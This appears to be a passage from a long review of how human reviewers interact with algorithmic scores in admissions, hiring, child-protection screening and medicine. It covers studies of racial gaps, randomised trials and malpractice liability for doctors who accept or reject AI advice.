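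Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect was not consistently larger when the scores were further apart. The researchers also found no clear effect among first-generation students or underrepresented minorities.

A small effect remains possible, because the margin of error runs from a decrease of about 0.2 percentage points to an increase of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would improve their chances by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out officers simply following the score, but the score could still have changed the decision in some close cases.

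The officers read essays and recommendation letters and considered applicants' backgrounds. The university intended the score to help them decide which applications needed attention, and did not use it to accept or reject anyone automatically. Lee and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the officers' professional judgement offset the arbitrary differences between the models. The result could also mean that the officers paid very little attention to the scores. Applicants with higher scores did get in more often, but that would happen even if no officer looked at the scores, because the models had learned to predict the university's decisions.

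Ignoring a score protects applicants from its quirks but also discards any useful information in it. The final decision can still be inconsistent, because two officers might disagree about the same essay. The experiment did not measure how much an applicant's chances depended on who read the file.

### Why review might help in one office and harm in another

The Jobindex and Joint Research Centre studies seem to conflict partly because they made different comparisons. At Jobindex, recruiters clearly improved on the AI's list, but differences between jobs make it unclear whether the AI improved on the recruiters. The Joint Research Centre study mainly tested how an AI affected the decisions of people who could decide alone. A biased system can make human decisions worse even when human review improves the system's decisions. An employer with a working recruitment team should care most about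 the first effect, while one that would otherwise automate everything should care about the second.

Whether reviewers can see gender and nationality may also matter a great deal. The Joint Research Centre's reviewers saw both facts for every applicant, and those with the generic AI saw grades for them too, while Jobindex had removed the most obvious cues. Hiding these cues could plausibly limit direct prejudice in CV searches, but it is hard in an interview and impossible when managers rate people they work with every day.

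Reviewers also need something useful to add. The Joint Research Centre gave its reviewers the same six facts the generic AI had, so when they overrode it, they mostly replaced its weighting of those facts with their own. Jobindex recruiters could read fuller CVs and search for people the AI had missed. They also contacted about 23 people per vacancy, so they could add a promising woman without necessarily rejecting a man. When a reviewer must choose one person from a pair, even a slight preference for one means rejecting the other.

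More time may also help. At Jobindex, the ratio was 0.734 among the candidates that recruiters in the AI group viewed, 0.783 among those whose details they opened, and 0.854 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think the ratio rose because recruiters paid closer attention. That is plausible, but the candidates they contacted also differ from those who only appeared in a search, so the figures do not isolate the effect of attention.

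Correcting the AI's list will not always be enough to prevent biased choices. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2019 study by Peng and colleagues in which gender-balanced lists reduced bias in some professions but not in others, where people had strong preferences of their own. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington laboratory experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. This improvement is modest, and it is unclear whether recruiters would sustain it through months of ordinary work.

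None of these studies changed one working condition at a time, so the explanations remain tentative. Repeating the Joint Research Centre's experiment with gender and nationality hidden would directly test one explanation. In the meantime, employers can examine their own records. Humphreys recommends looking for patterns of selective override instead of assuming that a tool works because managers use it. A recruiter could compare how often the AI's choices are overridden when it prefers men and when it prefers women, and a manager could check whether low ratings are overridden more often than high ones.

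## Child-protection workers who overrule a screening score

Child-protection hotlines provide the best evidence that overriding a score can improve decisions, although many of the reviewers described so far made decisions worse by doing so. American agencies receive about four million reports of abuse or neglect a year (Grimon and Mills, 2026, *Better Together?*), and workers often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. A needless investigation can frighten and stigmatise a family, and a missed case can end in a child's death.

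### From a phone call to a number

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. The tool matters for the other reports, about 85% of the total, which mostly concern neglect and which staff can choose not to investigate.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening process. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, judges how safe the children are and recommends whether to investigate. The caseworker runs the screening tool only after making this recommendation. A supervisor then reads the report and the score, and makes the final decision.

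The first version of the tool contained two statistical models. One estimated how likely a child was to be reported again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

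Scores of 15 or more counted as high risk. The county investigated by default if any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, and a supervisor who refused had to document the reasons. This rule covered 29% of the children whose cases staff could decide, and supervisors refused to investigate for 21% of those children.

The models used records of earlier reports, criminal cases, mental health treatment and public benefits. Race was not an input, but Black families in the county appear in such records more often. The score also left out the new allegation. One caseworker told Cheng's team that even a report that a father had killed the mother in front of the children would not change the score.

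Workers get little chance to learn from their decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that workers normally never hear what happened to a family afterwards, except in the rare cases where a child died or nearly died. A worker may therefore hear about a child the county failed to protect, but not about the families it investigated unnecessarily.

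### What workers changed

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a simple rule that would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no one else.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
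| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Workers departed from the rule about equally often for both groups, in 35% of decisions about Black children and 37% of those about white children. For every 100 Black children, they dropped about 22 investigations that the rule would have ordered and added 13 that it would not have, a net reduction of nine. For every 100 white children, however, they dropped about 18 and added 19 or 20, a net increase of two. Together, these changes narrowed the gap in investigation rates by 11 percentage points.

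The cutoff of 15 makes the tool look worse than most alternatives would, since it produces the second-largest gap of the cutoffs from 10 to 20. Cheng and colleagues chose it because it marks the start of the "high risk" band and would lead to about as many investigations as the county carried out. The workers' gap was still smaller than the tool's at every other cutoff they tried.

A smaller gap in investigation rates is not necessarily better. If the Black children in these reports are in greater danger on average, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. The tool was also more accurate than the workers by the researchers' measure (51.0% versus 46.5%).

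However, that measure is a poor guide to whether workers protected children. It counts an investigation as correct only if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. An investigation that got a family help and kept the child safely at home would count as a mistake. The decision can also change the outcome, since a child is more likely to enter foster care if the county investigates.

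Workers objected to both outcomes the tool predicted, repeat reports and foster care placement. Some people report each other out of spite, and Cheng's team watched a caseworker review a divorced couple's third round of unproven accusations. Children also enter foster care for reasons other than abuse, such as conflict with a parent. The tool's designers stopped using repeat reports as an outcome in 2018.

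The researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors to find out why workers disagreed with the score. In one case, a family with a long history of reports and mental health treatment scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating. In another, the tool recommended against investigating a mother accused of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The caseworker planned to investigate anyway, because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

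Nine of the 13 workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public agencies and too low if they did not. A family that pays for private therapy has fewer public records than one that uses a public clinic. Correcting for this would tend to narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race. Some workers also discounted reports they suspected of racial bias, while others insisted that they ignored race.

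These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the last decisions in the data. By then the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown workers figures on the racial gap before asking how they tried to be fair. The interviews show how workers reason about a score, but not how much each kind of reasoning contributed to the 11 points.

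### Did the tool also correct the workers?

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 to see whether introducing the tool had changed the workers' decisions. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

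Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, roughly the range where the default rule applies. The gap there shrank by six points, or about two-thirds. The rule made investigations of high-scoring families more common, and the results suggest that the additional investigations mainly involved white children whom workers would previously have passed over.

A made-up example shows how a tool with a 20-point gap of its own could reduce a gap of 11. In it, people report 100 Black and 100 white children, and 40 of the Black children and 20 of the white children have high scores. If staff followed the tool and investigated all the high scorers and no one else, the gap would be 20 points. Without the tool, staff investigate 30 of the 40 high-scoring Black children but only 10 of the 20 high-scoring white children. They also investigate 20 Black and 28 white children with lower scores.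 That makes 50 Black children and 38 white children, a gap of 12 points.

Now the county makes investigation the default for high scores. Staff investigate 34 of the 40 high-scoring children in one group and 17 of the 20 in the other, or 85% of each, and treat everyone else as before. The totals become 54 and 45, so the gap falls to nine points. This is smaller than the workers' earlier gap because they now treat high-scoring children in both groups alike, and smaller than the gap from using the tool alone because they also investigate some children with lower scores.

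Both studies can be right because Cheng and colleagues compare workers who use the tool to the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them to workers without it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because nobody designed the tool to work without human supervision. The objection is fair when judging whether the county was right to adopt the tool, but measuring what the workers contribute requires an estimate of what would happen without them. Cheng and colleagues accept that the county has never let the tool decide alone. They note that critics fear some agency may let a tool decide alone to save money, and the default rule is already a step in that direction.

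The evidence that workers reduced the racial gap in the tool's recommendations is stronger than the evidence that the tool reduced the gap in workers' decisions. Every child has a score, so Cheng and colleagues could count the children a cutoff would select. They did not think they could credit the tool with changes over time, because the county had introduced it for all cases at once and made other changes around the same time. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the same county in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found no significant change in racial gaps after the tool was introduced.

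Rittenhouse and colleagues had a longer record and adjusted for the type of allegation, who made it and the children's ages. But in their yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, although the improvement lasted among high-scoring families. Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract with the county. They still work with the county and disclose interests in a data consultancy. These ties are a reason to want confirmation from people with no stake in the tool, though they do not make the result wrong.

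Their other results suggest that children did not become less safe as the gap shrank. The county became less likely to turn away a report about a child who then entered foster care within six months. This happened in 2.7% of cases involving Black children, down from 3.0%, and in 1.2% of those involving only white children, down from 1.5%. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. A general trend is unlikely to explain this decline, because investigations that confirmed no allegation became more common over the same period among the abuse reports that the county had to investigate regardless of score.

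The tool may have made workers more consistent too. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap for each of 29 workers. Before the tool, several workers had very large gaps, and afterwards the gaps were much more alike. Some workers handled as few as 20 reports in one of the periods, so part of the earlier spread was probably due to chance.

### When the software showed the wrong score

From August 2016 until late 2017, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Fogliato and colleagues explain that live database queries sometimes returned zeros in error, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. The county found and disclosed the fault, so the researchers could compare the scores workers saw with those they should have seen.

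After the tool arrived, workers made decisions closer to its scores, but they followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. When a score was too low, they generally still looked into the families that needed investigation. The hotline workers had the caller's account and could look up the records that the software had misread, whereas the students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who adjusted the worst recommendations least, had only the profile that the model had used.

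The one exception was that workers relied slightly too much on the tool when they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit this same default rule with reducing the racial gap. A default can make reviewers more consistent when the score is right, but it also makes a wrong score harder to reject.

The fault was a mild test because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and Rittenhouse and colleagues add that few families were affected. The result also does not show that workers noticed anything wrong. A worker who decides mainly from the phone call will disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one, even without suspecting the software. Whether the worker suspects a fault hardly matters for the child, but a county should not count on its staff to report the next one. Chouldechova was the first author of an earlier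 paper on the tool's development and fairness, so this study was not entirely the work of outsiders.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They read each allegation aloud and discussed it until they agreed. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk of foster care. The score was based on past records and did not take the new allegation into account.

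The researchers then checked statewide hospital records. Children whose families had been assigned a visible score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% limit. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and that result was within the limit. Grimon and Mills had named the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combined them.

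Teams that had the score investigated different families, but they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm later. In their notes, teams with the score wrote more about custody, siblings and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. The benefits were largest in cases that the teams found uncertain or discussed at length.

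If this is right, the usual measures of reliance would be misleading. A manager who saw that high scores did not lead to more investigations might wrongly conclude that the teams were ignoring the tool.

The law did not allow a test in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers estimated the result. They took the families whose scores the teams had not seen and assumed that the algorithm would have selected the 30% with the highest scores for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. This put each child in one of four groups.

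| Team's real decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm assumed if the algorithm had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Same as the real harm |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | Same as the real harm |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | No worse than the real harm |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Real harm minus an assumed benefit from investigation |

The third assumption favours the algorithm, because it means that cancelling a team's investigation never hurts a child. For the fourth group, the researchers tried a range of benefits. At realistic values, teams with the score did better than the algorithm even under this assumption, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

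Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. Their trial provides fairly good evidence that the score helped the teams. For children's health, however, the estimate does not rule out that the algorithm alone would have done as well as teams using it. The evidence is firmer on whom the algorithm would have investigated, because that only requires counting families. It would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than teams working without it did.

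The researchers also tested whether a default rule like Allegheny's would have helped. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate, later harm was far above average when the team had not seen the score, but close to average when it had. Teams that saw the score were already finding most of the endangered children in this group, so forcing them to investigate the rest would have prevented little additional harm. The rule may matter more in Allegheny, where one supervisor makes the final decision.

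The score may also have corrected a bias in the teams' decisions. Without it, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, a gap that largely disappeared with the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups of children. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a statistical command, and in the 2026 version they describe the reductions as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

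Vaithianathan's research centre built the Colorado tool and supplied Grimon and Mills with the scores and group assignments. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, and they measured harm with hospital records that its developers did not have, so their study is the most independent evidence that such a tool protects children.

### Small effects that faded

A similar tool had much less effect in another large county in the western United States. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, so the afternoon meetings served as a rough comparison group.

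Teams with access to the score investigated slightly fewer low-risk families and sent more of the cases they pursued to a less intrusive kind of assessment. Haim and Vaithianathan report no increase in investigations of high-risk families. The effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Teams may have learned from the score or stopped taking it seriously, or the score may have become less accurate.

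These results need more caution than the trial's. The paper's methods section describes comparing morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, but according to its discussion, unreliable time records made such a comparison impossible. Some of its tables also show more investigations of high-risk families when the score was available, which contradicts the main text. The general finding still has some credibility because Vaithianathan, whose centre develops such tools, had no obvious reason to report disappointing results.

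The trial in Colorado cannot rule out similar fading. The tool's benefits held steady for the first three-quarters of the children but were not visible in the last quarter. Grimon and Mills point out that these last children had little time to appear in hospital records before the data ended. That is a reasonable explanation, but a decline in the tool's influence would produce the same pattern.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume an investigation for high-risk families unless the team gives reasons against it. They argue that the score predicts removal from home better than the staff's decisions do. But the law requires staff to judge whether the new allegation suggests that a child is in danger, not to predict removal, and the score does not take the allegation into account. A complaint can be much more or less serious than the family's history would suggest.

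### Outside information and group discussion

Hotline workers knew they heard information that the system lacked. Most of the judges in Angelova's study also had facts that the algorithm lacked, but used them badly. The hotline workers may have been helped by the fact that the missing information was the main subject of the decision. The Colorado agency arranged this partly on purpose by choosing a tool that covered only family history, which made it clear to workers that assessing the allegation was still their job. More data might have made the score more accurate but the division of labour harder to see.

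Allegheny's caseworkers and supervisors also sat in one room and often asked colleagues about difficult cases. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this helped cancel out individual biases, but they did not measure this effect. In Colorado, larger teams had somewhat fairer results with the tool on some measures, but harm to children was not detectably lower. The county did not assign team sizes at random.

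In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, but each person could leave the monitoring to the other. Members of a team that must agree on each family in turn can do that less easily, because anyone who doubts the score can ask the others why they trust it.

Discussion and outside information were not enough by themselves in Haim and Vaithianathan's county. Teams there had both, and about 15 minutes for each family, but the score still had little effect. None of these studies gave the same cases and scores to individuals and to groups, so the value of discussion is unknown. An agency could test this by randomly assigning some reports to one worker and others to a team, then comparing what happened to the children.

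## Doctors who accept or reject AI advice and the law of malpractice

A doctor who wrongly dismisses AI advice may face a malpractice suit, whereas a hotline worker who wrongly dismisses a risk score may never learn of the mistake. In the United States, a malpractice claim usually depends on whether the doctor met the standard of care. Expert witnesses for each side describe normal practice, and jurors decide between them. Most cases settle before trial, for an amount that depends partly on what both sides expect a jury to do.

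### Eight combinations of advice and response

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how existing law would probably treat a doctor who uses AI. In their example, a hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system may recommend the standard dose or an unusual one, and for simplicity, the example assumes that only one of them will work. The advice may therefore be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may accept or reject it.

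| AI recommends | The advice is | Doctor | Dose given | Patient harmed? | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Accepts | Standard | No | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Unusual | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Accepts | Standard | Yes | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unusual | No | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Accepts | Unusual | No | No |
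| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Standard | Yes | No |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Accepts | Unusual | Yes | Yes |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Standard | No | No |

The patient is harmed in four of the eight cases. The doctor risks liability in only two of those, and gave the unusual dose in both. A doctor who gives the standard dose has a defence whatever the AI recommended, even if it correctly recommended a different dose.

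Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always accepts the advice will harm 20 patients and could lose a lawsuit over each one. The law would favour a doctor who always rejects the advice, because that doctor would have a good defence in every case despite harming 80 patients.

This is why Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" way for a doctor to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). If the AI recommends what the doctor would have done anyway, agreeing carries no extra risk. But a tool that only confirms normal practice can save time without improving treatment. Sara Gerke, one of Price's two co-authors, gave the same advice in an interview with Medical Economics (2025), but added that jurors may come to see following AI advice as reasonable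 even when it departs from traditional care.

Fear of liability could also affect when doctors consult AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model by a researcher named Dai, in which doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. Consulting it in an uncertain case creates a legal risk, because the doctor may want to reject its advice and then have to explain why. Yet a second opinion would be most useful in uncertain cases. The model predicts how doctors who worry about lawsuits would behave, but it does not measure how common this behaviour is.

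The standard of care can change as doctors' habits change. According to HealthExec, a healthcare news site, Price and colleagues expected doctors to be able to defend an unusual treatment by citing AI advice well before they became liable for rejecting such advice. One reason is that many American courts protect doctors who follow the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. That rule could protect early users of AI and, later, the last doctors who work without it.

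Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, also writing in 2019, worried instead that if following AI became the standard of care, doctors might defer to it until they lost the skill to notice its mistakes. The respectable-minority rule makes this less likely in the near future, because doctors could keep to older methods without losing their legal protection.

### How potential jurors rate the doctor's choice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether ordinary people would judge doctors as the scheme predicts. In March 2020, the researchers gave American adults one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from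 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. About 2,060 people finished the survey, and the researchers analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks.

Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. This table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean the decision was rated more reasonable.

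| Dose given | AI had recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints the German doctors' 6.07 as "60.07", which is clearly a typing error.)

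As the scheme predicts, participants in every group gave the lowest rating to a doctor who rejected standard advice and gave the unusual dose. The scheme also predicts that a doctor who receives unusual advice is much safer rejecting it, but participants did not agree. The Americans in 2020 rated accepting the unusual advice slightly higher than rejecting it, and in the three later groups the two ratings were statistically equivalent.

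In the first experiment, the average rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was, and 0.68 points higher when the dose was standard, whether or not the AI had recommended it. The AI's support therefore raised ratings nearly twice as much as following standard practice did. In the 2023 American sample, those effects were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly call this a replication, since the pattern was the same, but the legal value of the AI's support looks much smaller. The wording of the question also changed between the studies, so the drop does not show that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

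Something other than deference to a machine may explain participants' judgments. Because the patient always came to harm, the advice was bad when the doctor accepted it and apparently good when the doctor rejected it. Some participants may have judged the doctor who rejected it harshly in hindsight. Neither study included a version in which the advice came from a human specialist, so participants might have been just as hard on a doctor who ignored a colleague.

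Doctors also cannot estimate their chance of losing a case from these ratings, because no participant gave a verdict. A rating of 4.55 is compatible with either a small or a large share of votes against the doctor. Participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. The German doctors came from four university hospitals and may be more comfortable with new technology than the experts a court would appoint. The studies are good evidence against the idea that jurors will automatically punish a doctor for trusting a computer, but they tested only one scenario, involving one drug.

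### A radiologist who misses what the AI flagged

A missed finding on a scan fits the eight combinations less well. The dispute is about whether the radiologist read the scan competently, so the radiologist cannot cite a standard dose as a defense. If the AI flagged the problem, the patient's lawyer can argue that a competent reader would have seen it too.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 others read about one who had missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the story and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

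| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; participants learn that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; participants learn that 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Without information about error rates, rejecting an AI flag raised the share who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. The AI's agreement did not reliably help the radiologist, since the differences from the version without AI were small enough to be chance.

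Telling participants the AI's error rate changed this in the brain bleed story. Participants who learned that the AI was wrong about only 1% of the scans it cleared were much more lenient toward a radiologist who had also missed the bleed. They may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a good system missed it. Participants who learned that half of the AI's flags were false were also much more lenient toward a radiologist who had rejected one. The effects in the cancer story were smaller, with drops of six or seven points that could easily be due to chance, since each version had only about 136 people.

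Reminding people that the AI is imperfect may make them more forgiving of imperfect radiologists, as the researchers suggest, but it doesn't necessarily help jurors reach the right answer. If half of a tool's flags are false, the other half are real, so a flag is an excellent reason to look at the scan again. An AI missing the same bleed is good evidence that the bleed was hard to see only if the radiologist read the scan independently, because a wrong suggestion can mislead radiologists, as the mammogram experiment showed.

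Jurors would learn more from how often this radiologist is right when rejecting a flag. Suppose a tool flags 200 scans, of which 100 show a bleed and 100 are false alarms. The radiologist finds 98 of the bleeds and orders further tests for three of the false alarms. The radiologist has then dismissed 99 flags, 97 of them correctly, but a jury will hear only about the two missed bleeds. Jurors can infer from the tool's false-alarm rate that a rejected flag may have been wrong, but a hospital that kept records of dismissed flags could also tell them how often the radiologist was right to dismiss one.

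How a radiologist works with the AI may also matter. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes another experiment by the same team, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read that an AI had flagged a brain bleed and a radiologist had missed it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other, once before seeing it and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

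Reading first could also improve the diagnosis, since Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice did less harm when people had already made their own judgement. But in the *Nature Health* story, the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading did not help. Participants were responding to evidence of care, and a hurried second look would leave much the same record as a thorough one. A hospital might adopt double reading to protect itself but catch few extra bleeds. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, adds that nobody knows whether double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

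### The incentive to defer and its cost

Baird, quoted by Penn State, thinks these attitudes discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. They can easily avoid that risk by ordering another test whenever the AI flags a possible problem. Patients then face the worry and discomfort of follow-up, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

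In the example of 99 dismissed flags, a radiologist who ordered a test for every one of those patients would catch two more bleeds but order 97 needless tests. That is worthwhile only if missing a bleed is at least 49 times as bad as ordering a needless test. If the hospital, after considering its patients' interests, judges it to be 30 times as bad, it should want the radiologist to keep dismissing those flags. But if the prospect of a lawsuit makes a missed bleed feel twice as bad to the radiologist, it will seem 60 times as bad as a needless test, and the radiologist will order all 99 tests.

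Fear of blame may push bail judges towards caution in a similar way. Extra caution can be right, though. A missed brain bleed can kill, and many people would put the ratio well above 49, in which case fear of a lawsuit would lead the radiologist to the right decision. The legal incentive does harm when the AI produces many false alarms, further tests are risky or expensive, and the condition is not very dangerous.

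Some radiologists feel this pressure. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool for finding brain bleeds, and 32% worried about their legal position when they overrode it. About 31% agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Only 6% said they looked less carefully at a scan that the AI had cleared. That self-reported figure is open to some doubt, because the pilots in Mosier's simulator sincerely remembered seeing evidence that was not there. The survey did not measure whether the worried radiologists ordered more tests.

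The incentive is different for treatment advice. In the chemotherapy experiments, doctors who received unusual advice had little to gain legally from accepting or rejecting it, which leaves them room to use their judgement. The pressure to agree was strongest when the AI recommended normal practice. A doctor with good reason to think a patient needs unusual treatment then has to go against both the guidelines and the AI, and patients with rare conditions may be worse off as a result.

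### Hospitals and developers

An injured patient will often sue the hospital as well. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so vicarious liability may not apply, but some courts still hold the hospital liable if it presented the doctor as part of its staff and the patient relied on that.

The hospital can also be negligent itself. American hospitals must take reasonable care to check a doctor's competence and record before the doctor starts practising there, and periodically afterwards. A patient could argue that a hospital owes similar care when it chooses an AI system, for example by asking what errors the system has made and whether anyone has tested it on similar patients. Courts might find it odd to treat buying software like hiring a doctor, and they are even less likely to make hospitals supervise each recommendation as it appears.

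*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, an older case about jaw implants, shows how a court might approach the problem. The New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable, or liable without proof of carelessness, for a defective implant that the treating doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant's safety. The judges worried that such a duty would raise costs while duplicating the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. That worry has less force for AI tools that the FDA has never reviewed, but few hospitals have the expertise to test a complex model themselves.

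Suing the developer is difficult for other reasons. Suppose a developer trained a dosing system mainly on data from white patients, and the system recommends a harmful dose for a Black patient. The patient could argue that the design was defective or that the developer failed to warn doctors about the limitation. But most American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software because they have tended to see it as a service that supports the doctor, who makes the final decision. The doctor's power to override the system therefore helps to protect the developer, even though the juror experiments suggest that using it can increase the doctor's own risk of liability.

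Federal law blocks some claims against developers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA cleared because it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. As of 2024, almost all AI devices had been cleared through substantial equivalence and only three had premarket approval, so this protection covered very few of them. It is less clear whether federal law blocks claims over new kinds of device that reach the market through a third route, De Novo classification.

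A contract can shift liability to the party best able to control the risk. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for it and accepts liability for injuries it causes. A hospital could ask other developers for similar terms, and a refusal might be a sign that the developer lacks confidence in its product.

Very little case law addresses how far a doctor may rely on AI advice or reject it. Kusterbeck, writing for the medical publisher Relias Media, reports that Neel Guha of Stanford and a colleague reviewed 51 malpractice cases involving AI or other software. Most concerned defective or malfunctioning software, not a doctor's response to plausible advice. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still gave the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason to rely on simulated ones. Malpractice suits can take years, and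 settlements usually stay private, so courts may not give clear answers until the tools in dispute are long out of date. Until then, the table of eight combinations is an informed prediction about the law, and the juror experiments are evidence about one part of a trial.

### The federal rule on discrimination

Malpractice law compensates individual patients, so it is a poor way to find out whether a hospital's use of AI disadvantages a whole group. A separate federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, addresses that problem. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it as part of a wider rule against discrimination in healthcare (Federal Register, 2024). It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, which according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024) now include any provider paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

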